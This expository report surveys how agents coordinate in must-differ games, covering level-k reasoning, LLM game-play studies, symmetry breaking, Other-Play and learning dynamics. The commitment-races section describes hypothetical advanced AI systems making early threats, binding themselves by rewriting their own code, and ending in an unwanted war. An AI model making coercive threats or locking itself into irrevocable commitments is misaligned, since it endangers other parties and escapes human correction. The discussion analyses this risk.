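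| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

The results follow the parity rule almost perfectly. When mismatched pairs could see counts, they earned a few points by luck. As the agents switched back and forth, the counts of the two options evened out, the model's choice became less predictable, and the agents sometimes happened to choose different options.

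Mu and colleagues explain the results slightly differently, saying that an agent works best with a partner exactly one step above or below it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it used depths of 0, 1 and 2, where the only possible odd difference is one. In the two-option game, a depth-3 agent should do just as well with a depth-0 partner as with a depth-2 partner. In a kitchen, with many more possible actions, being exactly one step apart may matter more.

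### Agents that estimate their partner's depth

Mu and colleagues designed an adaptive agent to deal with unknown partners. Before each move, it predicts what a partner at depth 0, 1 or 2 would do. Afterwards, it checks which of the three predictions were right.

Two ways of using this record were tried. Under Follow-the-Leader, the agent uses the depth with the fewest wrong predictions so far. Under Hedge, each depth has a weight, and the agent picks a depth at random with probabilities in proportion to the weights. Each wrong prediction multiplies that depth's weight by about 0.37. Suppose the partner stays put after a collision. Depths 0 and 2 both predicted a switch, so they lose weight, and the chance that the agent picks depth 1 next time rises from 33% to 58%.

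Both versions worked well with partners of fixed depth. Follow-the-Leader scored the full 75 points with partners at depth 0 or 2 and lost only one round with partners at depth 1. Hedge scored between 70 and 73 because it still sometimes picked the wrong depth. In Overcooked, adaptive agents also did well in cross-play, where an agent is tested with independently made partners. They took 48 or 49 steps on average, compared with 56 to 65 for fixed-depth agents.

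In self-play, where an agent meets a copy of itself, Follow-the-Leader scored 0 in the must-differ game. Under the rule, each agent assumes after the opening collision that its partner is at depth 0 and will switch, so both stay. Each then concludes that its partner is at depth 1 and will stay again, so both switch. All three depths now have one error each, and the agents return to their first assumption. Both agents learn from the same evidence in the same way, so they never end up at different walls.

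Two Hedge agents scored 68 points when they saw the last move and 64 when they saw counts. Mu and colleagues attribute these scores to Hedge's greater capacity for exploration. Its random draws let two identical agents make different guesses about each other, so they can then pass each other. On the narrower grid, two Hedge agents took 8.6 steps, while two Follow-the-Leader agents took 27.2. In Overcooked, the two pairs took almost the same number of steps, 50.5 and 51.2, so identical agents evidently had other ways to start acting differently there.

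Depth matters less when there are more ways to succeed and when agents choose less predictably. Mu and colleagues tested this by adding a third option to the must-differ game, so that two of the three options worked against any move. They also raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes its output more random. Pairs whose depths were equal or two apart now scored between 35 and 66 points, while pairs one step apart scored between 47 and 74.

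Random choices would earn 50 points on average in this game, so one of the supposedly well-matched pairs did slightly worse than chance. Mu and colleagues also made both changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. But the corridor is close to the worst case for agents that reason to equal depths, because it has only two walls and rewards only one response to each prediction.

### How deeply language models reason

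Most estimates of language models' depth of reasoning come from the guessing game. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found that models played it with more sophistication than the people in the original experiments. The study tested five popular models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to HSE University, where some of the researchers work. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) puts the models' guesses at around 18, compared with 37 for people. On Nagel's scale, that is about 2.5 steps for the models and 0.7 for people.

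A guess of 18 is too low against people who average 37, since the winning number would be about 24.5. The models overrated their opponents, and HSE University headlined its account "AI Overestimates How Smart People Are". They also missed an easier point about the two-player game, where the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so choosing 0 can never lose. Missing this suggests that they were partly following a familiar line of reasoning instead of analysing the game they were given.

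In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to play against humans, against other AI models, or against "AI models like you", fifty times each. For 21 models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but a model could produce the same pattern just by associating AI with perfect logic. A guess of 0 also might not win. Among the other seven models, one typically guessed 50 against every kind of opponent and another guessed 33, and opponents like these would raise the winning number above 0.

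People seem to make a similar assumption about models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people choose lower numbers when playing against language models than against other people.

*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025) reports lower depths, between 0 and 1, which are below the usual human results. The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement. Teo tested only the Qwen 2.5 family, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that a model's size determines its depth. These models also adjusted differently from people in a repeated game about paying into a shared pot, where people's contributions fell over the rounds while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) finds that models tend to be fairer, more cooperative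 or closer to Nash equilibrium than people, depending on the kind of game.

The guessing game is also a poor test for models that have probably read its solution many times. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses less familiar games in which each depth leads to a different action. In one, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player who asks for 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for 1 less gets a bonus of 8. If a level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The corridor would not work for this test, because depths 0 and 2 lead to the same wall.

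Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's depth to four models and checked whether each played exactly one step deeper, up to depth 10. Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but it was within one step at least 91% of the time. Beyond depth 4, it consistently stopped one step short. It worked out each best response correctly but went through too few of them.

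In the guessing game, stopping one step short makes little difference, especially at high levels. But in the corridor, if a robot knows that its partner is at depth 6 and reasons only 6 steps itself instead of 7, it goes to the same wall as its partner every time.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least noisy records, accuracy varied widely by game, from 81–91% in the game of asking for amounts to 3% or less in a game about dividing a fixed sum. An adaptive agent in the corridor has an easier task because it only has to infer whether its partner's depth is odd or even.

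### Coordination by accident

If equal depths cause collisions, differences in depth might help people coordinate. Economists have looked for this effect in market-entry games, where several people simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. In the version that Camerer and colleagues analysed, a player who enters gets 1 if there is room for all entrants and 0 otherwise, while a player who stays out gets 0.5. This is a must-differ game with many players, since some have to enter and others stay out.

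In experiments, the number of people who enter the market closely tracks its size, even though they can't communicate and sometimes play only once. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that this result, in his own early experiments, looked "like magic" to a psychologist.

Camerer and colleagues offer an explanation. Depth-0 players enter half the time. Depth-1 players enter if the market has room for more than half of the players. Depth-2 players enter only if they expect the shallower players to leave room. The deeper players act as if they were moving later and had seen what the others did. This solves the problem as taking turns does in the corridor, even though everyone in the market moves at once.

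The same model correctly predicts that too many people enter small markets and too few enter large ones, because its depth-0 players enter half the time regardless of market size. The estimated average depth in these games is only 0.73, so this pattern takes surprisingly little reasoning.

The effect is weaker for pairs. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* analyzes a game in which two players score only if one enters and the other stays out, and the one who enters earns more. Players at odd depths enter and players at even depths stay out. If a share v of the population is at odd depths, a random pair succeeds with probability 2v(1 − v), which is at most one half. This can still exceed the success rate in the symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium. If entering pays three times as much as staying out, each player in that equilibrium enters 75% of the time, and the pair succeeds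 only 37.5% of the time.

In the corridor, where neither wall is better than the other, even this advantage disappears. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose depths follow the cognitive hierarchy model with τ at 1.5 and the shared habit is to go north. Players at depths 1, 3 and 4 then go south and everyone else goes north. The alternation breaks down at depth 4 because a player at that depth expects a mixture of partners, slightly more of whom go north. About 51% of people go south and 49% go north, so a random pair passes almost exactly half the time, as it would if both people tossed coins.

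There is also evidence against the explanation itself. Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which options stand out to people, and used the results as the level-0 habit. The resulting level-k models could not explain how people played a must-differ game, even when Wolff allowed different options to stand out to different people. The survey cites another experiment in which a person's depth in one game was only weakly related to their depth in another, so depth may not be a stable trait. It also describes a study of how 2,233 internet providers decided in 1997 whether to offer faster modems. A cognitive hierarchy model estimated the managers' average depth at 2.67, but it fitted their choices no better than an equilibrium model with some random error.

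Differences in how many steps ahead people reason therefore seem a plausible but unproven explanation for why crowds divide themselves up so well. According to the survey, this coordination is an accidental by-product and wouldn't work if everyone thought alike.

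## Why identical agents struggle to act differently

Two robots that run the same deterministic program and make the same observations can't pass each other in the corridor, however sophisticated the program is, because they never choose different walls. Identical robots start in the same internal state, and a deterministic program turns a state and an observation into exactly one action and one new state. Both robots therefore take the same action and end up in the same new state. If they collide at the north wall, each observes that both are there, so their observations match again and so do their next actions.

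Better prediction can't help a deterministic agent act differently from an exact copy of itself. If a robot correctly predicts that its copy will go north, it must be going north too, which is not the best response when the two need to differ. In a must-differ game, such an agent is therefore always wrong about its copy if it plays the best response to its prediction.

More memory doesn't help either. *On the Self-stabilization of Mobile Robots in Graphs* (2007) proves a version of this result for software agents that travel around a cyclic network and leave each other notes. That version holds even if the agents have infinite memory and infinite room for notes.

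### Computers without names

Computer scientists call this problem leader election. The computers in a network must choose exactly one of themselves as leader. In an anonymous network, the computers have no names or numbers and all run the same program. As *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) recounts, Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that no deterministic program can elect a leader in such a network, typically a ring. Every computer in the ring has the same information, so when one nominates itself, all the others do too.

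Angluin also showed that programs can elect a leader if they use chance. But *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that no such program can guarantee a leader within any fixed time. A program that could would have to succeed even when every computer got the same coin tosses. Writing those tosses into the program in advance would then give a deterministic program that elects a leader, which is impossible.

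*Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) studies computers that can tell when a message arrives but can't use its content. If the network is symmetric about one of its links, no program that is sure to stop can elect a leader more than half the time, even if it uses coin tosses.

### Where sameness helps

Identical deterministic robots always succeed in a matching game without predicting anything. Sameness can also help in the prisoner's dilemma. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora, who reason very similarly and have been caught robbing a bank. With the payoffs given earlier, exact copies either both cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that agents who know this should cooperate. He called such agents superrational.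 They assume that equally rational agents will reach the same conclusion, so they pick the action that is best if everyone picks it.

The usual objection comes from causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Dorothea's choice doesn't cause Theodora's, and whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gains a point by defecting. Both sides accept that exact copies will act alike, but they disagree about whether Dorothea may treat that fact as a reason to cooperate.

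Even if she may, the argument weakens when the twins are merely similar. Suppose Theodora makes the same choice as Dorothea with probability r. Cooperating then earns Dorothea an average of 3r, and defecting earns r + 4(1 − r). Cooperating is better only if r is above two thirds.

Superrationality helps little in the corridor, because no definite action is good if both robots take it. A superrational robot can only choose the probabilities for its actions that work best when its copy uses the same ones.

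### The ceiling on random choice

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculated how well agents can do when they all choose from the same probability distribution. In their proposition, N agents each choose one of K options without seeing the others' choices. Each agent independently picks option k with probability p(k).

Two agents both choose option k with probability p(k)², so the chance that they collide is the sum of these squares over all K options. The sum is smallest, at 1/K, when all options are equally likely. The agents therefore choose different options with probability at most 1 − 1/K, which is 1/2 in the corridor and 7/8 with eight options.

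Equal probabilities are also best for larger groups. Imagine that the agents draw one after another. The second avoids the first agent's option with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both earlier options with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on. The highest possible chance that all N agents choose different options is:

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

| Agents | Options | Highest chance that all differ |
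|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 22.2% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.24% |
| 23 | 365 | 49.3% |

The last row is the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people is slightly more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. The row with eight agents and eight options is more worrying for anyone who wants a team of copies to divide a list of jobs.

No program can raise this ceiling as long as the agents share one distribution. Yuan and colleagues note that it holds for every language model, shared prompt and temperature. Over a longer task, the chances of avoiding a collision in each round multiply. If two agents have to clear eight targets in four rounds without a collision, they succeed at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 of the time, or about 27%. Agents that can keep randomizing after a collision do better, but they lose time.

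In a matching game, agents can succeed 100% of the time by not randomising. This creates a conflict for agents that sometimes have to match and sometimes have to differ. Suppose robot A goes north 90% of the time and robot B goes north 10% of the time. They pass each other in the corridor 82% of the time, but if they need to meet at a door, the same probabilities lead them to the same one only 18% of the time. Yuan and colleagues proved that agents are certain to differ only if there is no option that both might choose, and certain to match only if their distributions are identical. Making the agents permanently different therefore helps them differ but makes it harder for them to match.

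### Differences that agents can use

The agents must differ in some way to beat the ceiling, but not every difference helps. Suppose two robots have different serial numbers and each knows only its own. They can't follow the rule "the lower number goes north", because neither knows whose number is lower. They could follow the rule "even numbers go north, odd numbers go south", but if each number is equally likely to be even or odd, this works no more often than having each robot toss a coin. *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks* (2012) finds that agents can elect a leader when their starting positions are asymmetric and they can learn this.

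Otherwise identical agents can differ in timing. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (Miller, Pelc and Yadav, 2020) studies identical devices that run the same deterministic program and can differ only in when they wake up. For some arrangements of wake-up times, this difference is enough to elect a leader. In the corridor, the robots could agree that whichever entered first takes the north wall, if both can tell which one that was.

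A neater solution is the rule "keep to your own right". The robots face opposite ways, so A's right-hand wall is B's left-hand wall. If both follow the rule, they move toward different walls and pass.

| The corridor, with relative labels | B keeps to its right | B keeps to its left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its right | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps to its left | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

With these labels, the corridor is a matching game, which identical robots always solve. Both robots follow the same instruction, but it sends them to different walls because they face opposite directions. Neither robot needs to know anything about the other's program.

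The trick works because a game's symmetries depend on how actions are labelled. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a symmetry as a relabelling of players and actions that leaves the payoffs unchanged. In matching pennies, for example, swapping the players changes the game, because one wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. But swapping one player's two actions as well restores the original game.

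Relative labels don't always lead identical agents to different choices. When two robots approach side-by-side charging bays from the same direction, the right-hand bay is the same bay for both. The robots also need to agree on which side is right. *Deterministic Symmetry Breaking in Ring Networks* (2015) studies agents on a ring that may not agree on which direction is clockwise. When they don't agree and their number is even, coordination can take many more rounds.

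Keeping left works just as well as keeping right, so robots from two different companies might choose different sides. Copies of one program will always choose the same side.

### Training agents to ignore arbitrary labels

Researchers call this last problem zero-shot coordination. Separate teams build agents that have to work together the first time they meet. The teams may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what the agents will do in a particular game.

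Self-play is the standard training method. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a lever game to show why it fails when agents are paired with strangers. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, a pair learns to pull one of the 1-point levers and scores 1 every time. But another pair will probably learn to pull a different one, so agents from the two pairs score nothing together. Strangers who choose at random among the nine levers score an average of 1/9, or about 0.11. Their best choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

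Other-Play trains agents to make this choice. Before each practice game, it shuffles the interchangeable labels separately for each agent, so one agent's lever 3 may be its partner's lever 7. The agents can then no longer coordinate by always pulling lever 3, but they can still coordinate by pulling the lever with a reward of 0.9. Self-play maximises the joint score J(π₁, π₂) of strategies π₁ and π₂, while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Hu and colleagues proved that if the labels have no shared meaning, no training rule used by both teams gives a better result than Other-Play.

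They then tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colours and numbers. The maximum score is 25. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play shuffled them.

| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Basic method with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
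| Basic method with an extra training task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents had developed private codes. One used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, while the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. The extra training task, predicting which cards were playable, also reduced such mismatches, so Other-Play explains only part of the best result.

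In a small test, twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by self-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Hu and colleagues had first tried training agents with level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchies, hoping these would discourage arbitrary choices. Neither method gave high scores in cross-play, which they found unsurprising in hindsight because both methods also fail in the lever game.

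Other-Play prevents agents from relying on a convention that their partner may not share, but it can't supply a convention, so it doesn't solve the corridor problem. If the walls differ only in name, then once the names are shuffled, the agents can only choose between them at random. A rule such as "keep right" doesn't help, because the mirror image of the corridor is an equally good corridor in which the rule would be "keep left". Hu and colleagues give the side of the road as an example of a choice that agents have no good way to make.

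Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding these can be as hard as finding the symmetries of an arbitrary network, a problem with no known fast general method. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes agents that learn useful symmetries from experience and coordinate better as a result, but their success depends heavily on which strategies they learn from. Several strategies can also be equally good under Other-Play but incompatible with each other, so *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a tie-breaking rule.

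More recent methods rely on something the agents can share. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents coordinate through what they are both paying attention to. Hayler and colleagues give language models a shared written statement of general principles, because models without one often pick an arbitrary convention and describe it as natural.

### A one-lane bridge

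Both walls are equally good for the robots in the corridor. Coordination is harder when one role is better than the other. Suppose two driverless cars reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each has to go or wait.

| One-lane bridge | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 5, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B goes with probability p, A scores an average of −10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 15p by going and 2p by waiting. These are equal when p is 5/17, or about 29%. So in the only equilibrium where both cars follow the same strategy, each goes about 29% of the time. They both wait with probability (12/17)², or about 50%, and crash with probability (5/17)², or about 9%. Each scores an average of 10/17, or about 0.59.

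If the cars took turns going first, each would average 3.5, but they would need a signal, such as a traffic light, to show whose turn it is. Even a car that always gave way would earn 2 per crossing, more than three times as much as in the symmetric equilibrium. Both cars would therefore be better off with an unfair rule, such as "northbound traffic goes first", than with no rule.

Superrational copies would do only slightly better. If both go with probability p, each earns 7p(1 − p) − 10p² on average, which peaks at 0.72 when p = 7/34, or about 21%. But a car maximizing only its own score would go every time, because that earns 1.91 if the other car goes only 21% of the time.

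Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Tewolde and colleagues warn that if each player looks for an equilibrium with unequal roles, each may find the one that suits it best, in which case both cars at the bridge would go.

### Committing first

A car could settle who goes by committing first. If A locks its accelerator and B sees this, B gets 2 points for waiting or −10 for crashing, so B waits and A gets 5. But B would like to do the same to A, and if each locks its accelerator before seeing the other do so, they crash. Deciding who commits first is another must-differ game in which both cars want the same role.

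Being good at prediction can be a disadvantage in such games. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015 and credited to an earlier post by Slepnev. A human and an AI agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent but knows how well it predicts, so the human writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

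The human, who is the worse predictor, gets $9 because the agent's number depends on the human's, but not the other way round. One reader of the post remarked that the result would be the same if the human wrote a number, showed it to the agent and left the room. Another noted that a rock resting on an accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken.

The prediction doesn't have to be perfect for the human to gain by asking for more. In a version with $3 to divide, the human can safely ask for $1 or try for $2. If the agent predicts correctly with probability p, asking for $2 earns 2p dollars on average, which is more than $1 when the agent is right more than half the time.

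The agent could protect itself by deciding to write 9 whatever it predicts. But if the human doesn't know this and also writes 9, both get nothing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this danger is general among agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever threats will work and give in to any threat they believe. Each wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitments, since it will give in to any it already knows about. The order of commitments therefore depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time.

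The group would do better if every agent thought longer before committing, but each agent gains by committing early, when it knows least. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. They use different textbook formulas for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted.

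Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early could make even such capable systems act before they were wise enough to see this coming. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, but Kokotajlo argues that software can bind itself far more firmly than people can, by changing its own code, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. Both arguments are plausible, but they show only that a race could happen, not how likely it is, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

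Commitments also have no effect on an agent that doesn't look at them. If both cars ignored each other's accelerators, neither would gain by locking its own, but they would be choosing blindly again, for an average of 0.59. Refusing to look is also a kind of commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence, proposed that agents should not simulate each other until they have committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and the post now claims only that its solution could stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from turning into a disaster.

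A more promising defence is for B to make early commitment worse for A than taking turns. Suppose B's policy is to go anyway with probability q when it sees that A has locked its accelerator. A then averages 5 − 15q. If q is above 10%, this is less than the 3.5 A would get from taking turns. If A knows about the policy, it has no reason to lock its accelerator, and B never has to risk a crash. But if A has already committed, following the policy with q just above 10% cuts B's average from 2 to about 0.8. B therefore has to announce its policy before A commits, and both cars have to agree that taking turns is fair.

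## Repeated adjustment: settling, cycling and staying wrong

Agents that meet repeatedly can revise their predictions after each round. With only two walls to choose from, the simplest way of revising either works at once or fails forever. But many decisions are about amounts, such as how fast to drive or how much to produce. An agent can then be slightly wrong and adjust slightly, and the outcome depends on whether the errors shrink or grow.

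### Corrections that overshoot

The standard example goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published a theory of competition between firms in 1838. Suppose several firms make the same product at no cost. The price is 120 minus their total output, or zero if the total is above 120. If a firm produces q and the others together produce R, the firm earns q(120 − R − q), which is highest when

q = (120 − R)/2

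The firm therefore cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the others produce, so the slope of its reaction here is −1/2.

Each firm expects the others to repeat last round's output, and all of them adjust at once. The table shows what each firm produces.

| Round | Two firms, from 0 | Three firms, from 0 | Four firms, from 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 22.5 |
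| 2 | 30 | 0 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 0 | 29.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 30 | 24 |

Two firms overshoot in every round, but by half as much each time, so they settle at 40. Three firms jump between 60 and 0 forever. Four firms that start one unit from the equilibrium move further from it each round.

If each of n firms produces one unit too much, each sees n − 1 extra units from the others and overcorrects by (n − 1)/2 units. The errors shrink only if (n − 1)/2 is below 1. More generally, if r is the slope of each firm's reaction, the firms settle when |(n − 1)r| < 1. Economists usually credit the result for two, three and four firms to a 1960 paper by Theocharis, but *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem* (Puu, 2006) points out that Palander published the general condition in 1939.

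Two agents can also have different slopes, r₁ and r₂. Each agent's error depends on the other's previous error, so over two rounds each error is multiplied by r₁ × r₂. The agents settle if this product is between −1 and 1. An agent that overreacts can therefore still settle with a partner that reacts weakly enough.

The four firms' errors can't grow forever, because output can't fall below zero. Puu showed that four or more firms with similar costs end up in a cycle in which they all stop producing every second round. Here, each firm alternates between producing 60 and 0. They never earn anything, because they sell nothing in one round and in the next their total output of 240 drives the price to zero. At the equilibrium, each would earn 24 × 24 = 576 per round.

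### Learning the cycle changes the cycle

Real firms would soon notice such a regular pattern. Puu therefore supposed that all the firms learn the two-round cycle and respond to what the others did two rounds ago instead of in the last round. With four firms, the sequence 0, 60 then continues as 60, 0, 0, 60, 60, 0, 0 and so on. The pattern now repeats every four rounds, so the firms are wrong again. If they all learn the four-round cycle, output starts to repeat every eight rounds.

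Puu proved that the firms can't learn any repeating pattern except the equilibrium. Suppose output repeats every T rounds and each firm plays its best response to what the others produced T rounds ago. The others are producing the same amounts now, so each firm is also playing its best response to their current output. The current outputs are therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which nothing changes from round to round.

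Puu concluded that firms in this model can't have correct expectations, and suspected that the same is true of any reasonable model of competition among a few firms. This goes too far, because the argument assumes that every firm learns the same pattern at the same time and moves all the way to its new best response.

### Moving part of the way

Suppose instead that each firm moves only a fraction L of the way from its current output to its best response. Economists and engineers call this damping. If all n firms are e units too high, their error in the next round is

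(1 − L)e − L(n − 1)e/2 = (1 − L(n + 1)/2)e

This is smaller in magnitude than e as long as L is below 4/(n + 1), so four firms settle if L is below 0.8. At L = 0.4, the factor is zero, and four firms that start from 0 move 40% of the way to 60, which takes them to the equilibrium of 24 in one round.

The right amount of damping depends on how many firms there are, so each firm has to know roughly how many others are adjusting. If ten firms each moved 40% of the way, their overshoot would grow by 20% every round. With a hundred firms, each has to move less than about 4% of the way to keep the overshoot from growing. At 2%, they quickly correct an error they all share, but a difference in output between two firms takes about 70 rounds to halve.

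Firms can also settle because they behave differently. If two of the four firms produce 24 every round, the other two react only to each other's changes and settle as they would in a two-firm market. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms make decisions in different ways, adding competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions. Adding identical firms has the opposite effect.

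### Settling between two targets

Agents that adjust in small steps can still settle on an outcome that meets neither agent's objective. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) studies two small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, that take turns revising a shared estimate. Each agent has its own set of examples and moves the estimate a small step towards the answer that best fits those examples.

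If their best answers differ, the estimate settles between them, and neither agent reaches its target. Suppose the estimate is a single number, A's target is 0 and B's is 10. If A's examples affect the estimate three times as strongly as B's, it settles at about 2.5, leaving A with an error of 2.5 and B with one of 7.5. When the estimate consists of many numbers, each agent does worst in the directions where the other's examples have the stronger effect. Cosentino and colleagues could calculate the final errors before the agents had exchanged anything, and runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on similar tasks agreed with their theory. They also found set-ups in which one agent reaches its target while the other keeps a permanent error.

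The result changed in another version, where B was willing to help A. B worked out from A's last step where A was heading, and chose a new target for itself every turn. The pair then reached A's answer within a few turns, faster than A could alone. But B had to know how strongly A's examples pulled in each direction, and the tasks were much simpler than a conversation between two language models. The experiment still shows that a compromise can be stable without either agent being wrong about the other.

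### Counting past choices

An agent that chooses between walls or doors can't move part of the way, but it can react less sharply by remembering more than the last round. In fictitious play, each agent tracks how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and plays its best response to them. If B has gone north in 7 of 10 rounds, A expects B to go north with probability 70%.

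George Brown proposed this around 1950 as a way to calculate solutions to games, which is why the play is "fictitious". In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) proved that it works for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In the chase between Holmes and Moriarty, for example, the share of rounds in which Moriarty goes on to Dover would approach the 60% that von Neumann calculated. The proof holds whether the players update at the same time or in turn, though Robinson noted that taking turns seemed to converge faster in examples.

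Fictitious play can also converge extremely slowly. The mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it would take four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice among n actions. If the players break ties unfavorably, the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/t^(1/n). With ten actions, halving it then takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

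Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may never settle. Lloyd Shapley published the first example in 1964. It is equivalent to a game with three doors in a circle, where A scores by choosing the same door as B, and B scores by choosing the next door clockwise from A's. If B is one door anticlockwise from A, neither scores. When they have been at the same door for long enough, B moves on to the next one. A eventually follows, and B moves on again. In the long run, each stage between moves lasts about 47% longer than the one before, so by the time it ends it makes up about a third of all the rounds played so far. This is enough to keep each door's share of the rounds from settling.

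People do something similar, but less extreme. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments in which fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two games with three actions each. Theory predicted that learning would settle in one game but not in the other if the payoffs were high enough. Average play was close to the equilibrium in both games, even though the players' choices cycled strongly.

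Fictitious play can fail to converge even when both agents want to match. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) gives an example. Rick and Cathy are in love but can't communicate, and once a day each picks one of seven pairs of horses on a merry-go-round. They most want to ride side by side, but they also like being able to see each other, and how much depends on who is ahead. From some starting histories, they chase each other around the circle forever, always on nearly opposite sides.

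In Foster and Young's remedy, each player remembers only the last m rounds and responds to a random sample of at most half of them. Because the two players' samples differ, they eventually break the cycle and match by chance. Once they have matched on the same choice for m rounds, every sample contains only that choice, so they keep making it. Foster and Young suspected that learners need both forgetting and randomness to be sure of coordinating in every game of this kind.

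### Right on average, wrong every round

Fictitious play converges in games with two players and two actions each, including the corridor, but only in the sense that the share of rounds in which each player chooses each action settles. Suppose two identical robots both go north in the first round and whenever their counts are tied.

| Round | Times the other has gone north and south | Predicted chance of north | Both robots go |
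|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | none | north |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 100% | south |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 50% | north |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 67% | south |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | 50% | north |
| 6 | 3 and 2 | 60% | south |
| 100 | 50 and 49 | 50.5% | south |

Each robot's prediction approaches 50%, which is both the actual share of rounds in which the other goes north and the probability in the corridor's mixed-strategy equilibrium. Yet the robots collide in every round and score nothing, whereas two robots that tossed coins would average 2.5 points. The counts record how often the other robot goes north but not when, so the robots never detect that they always move together.

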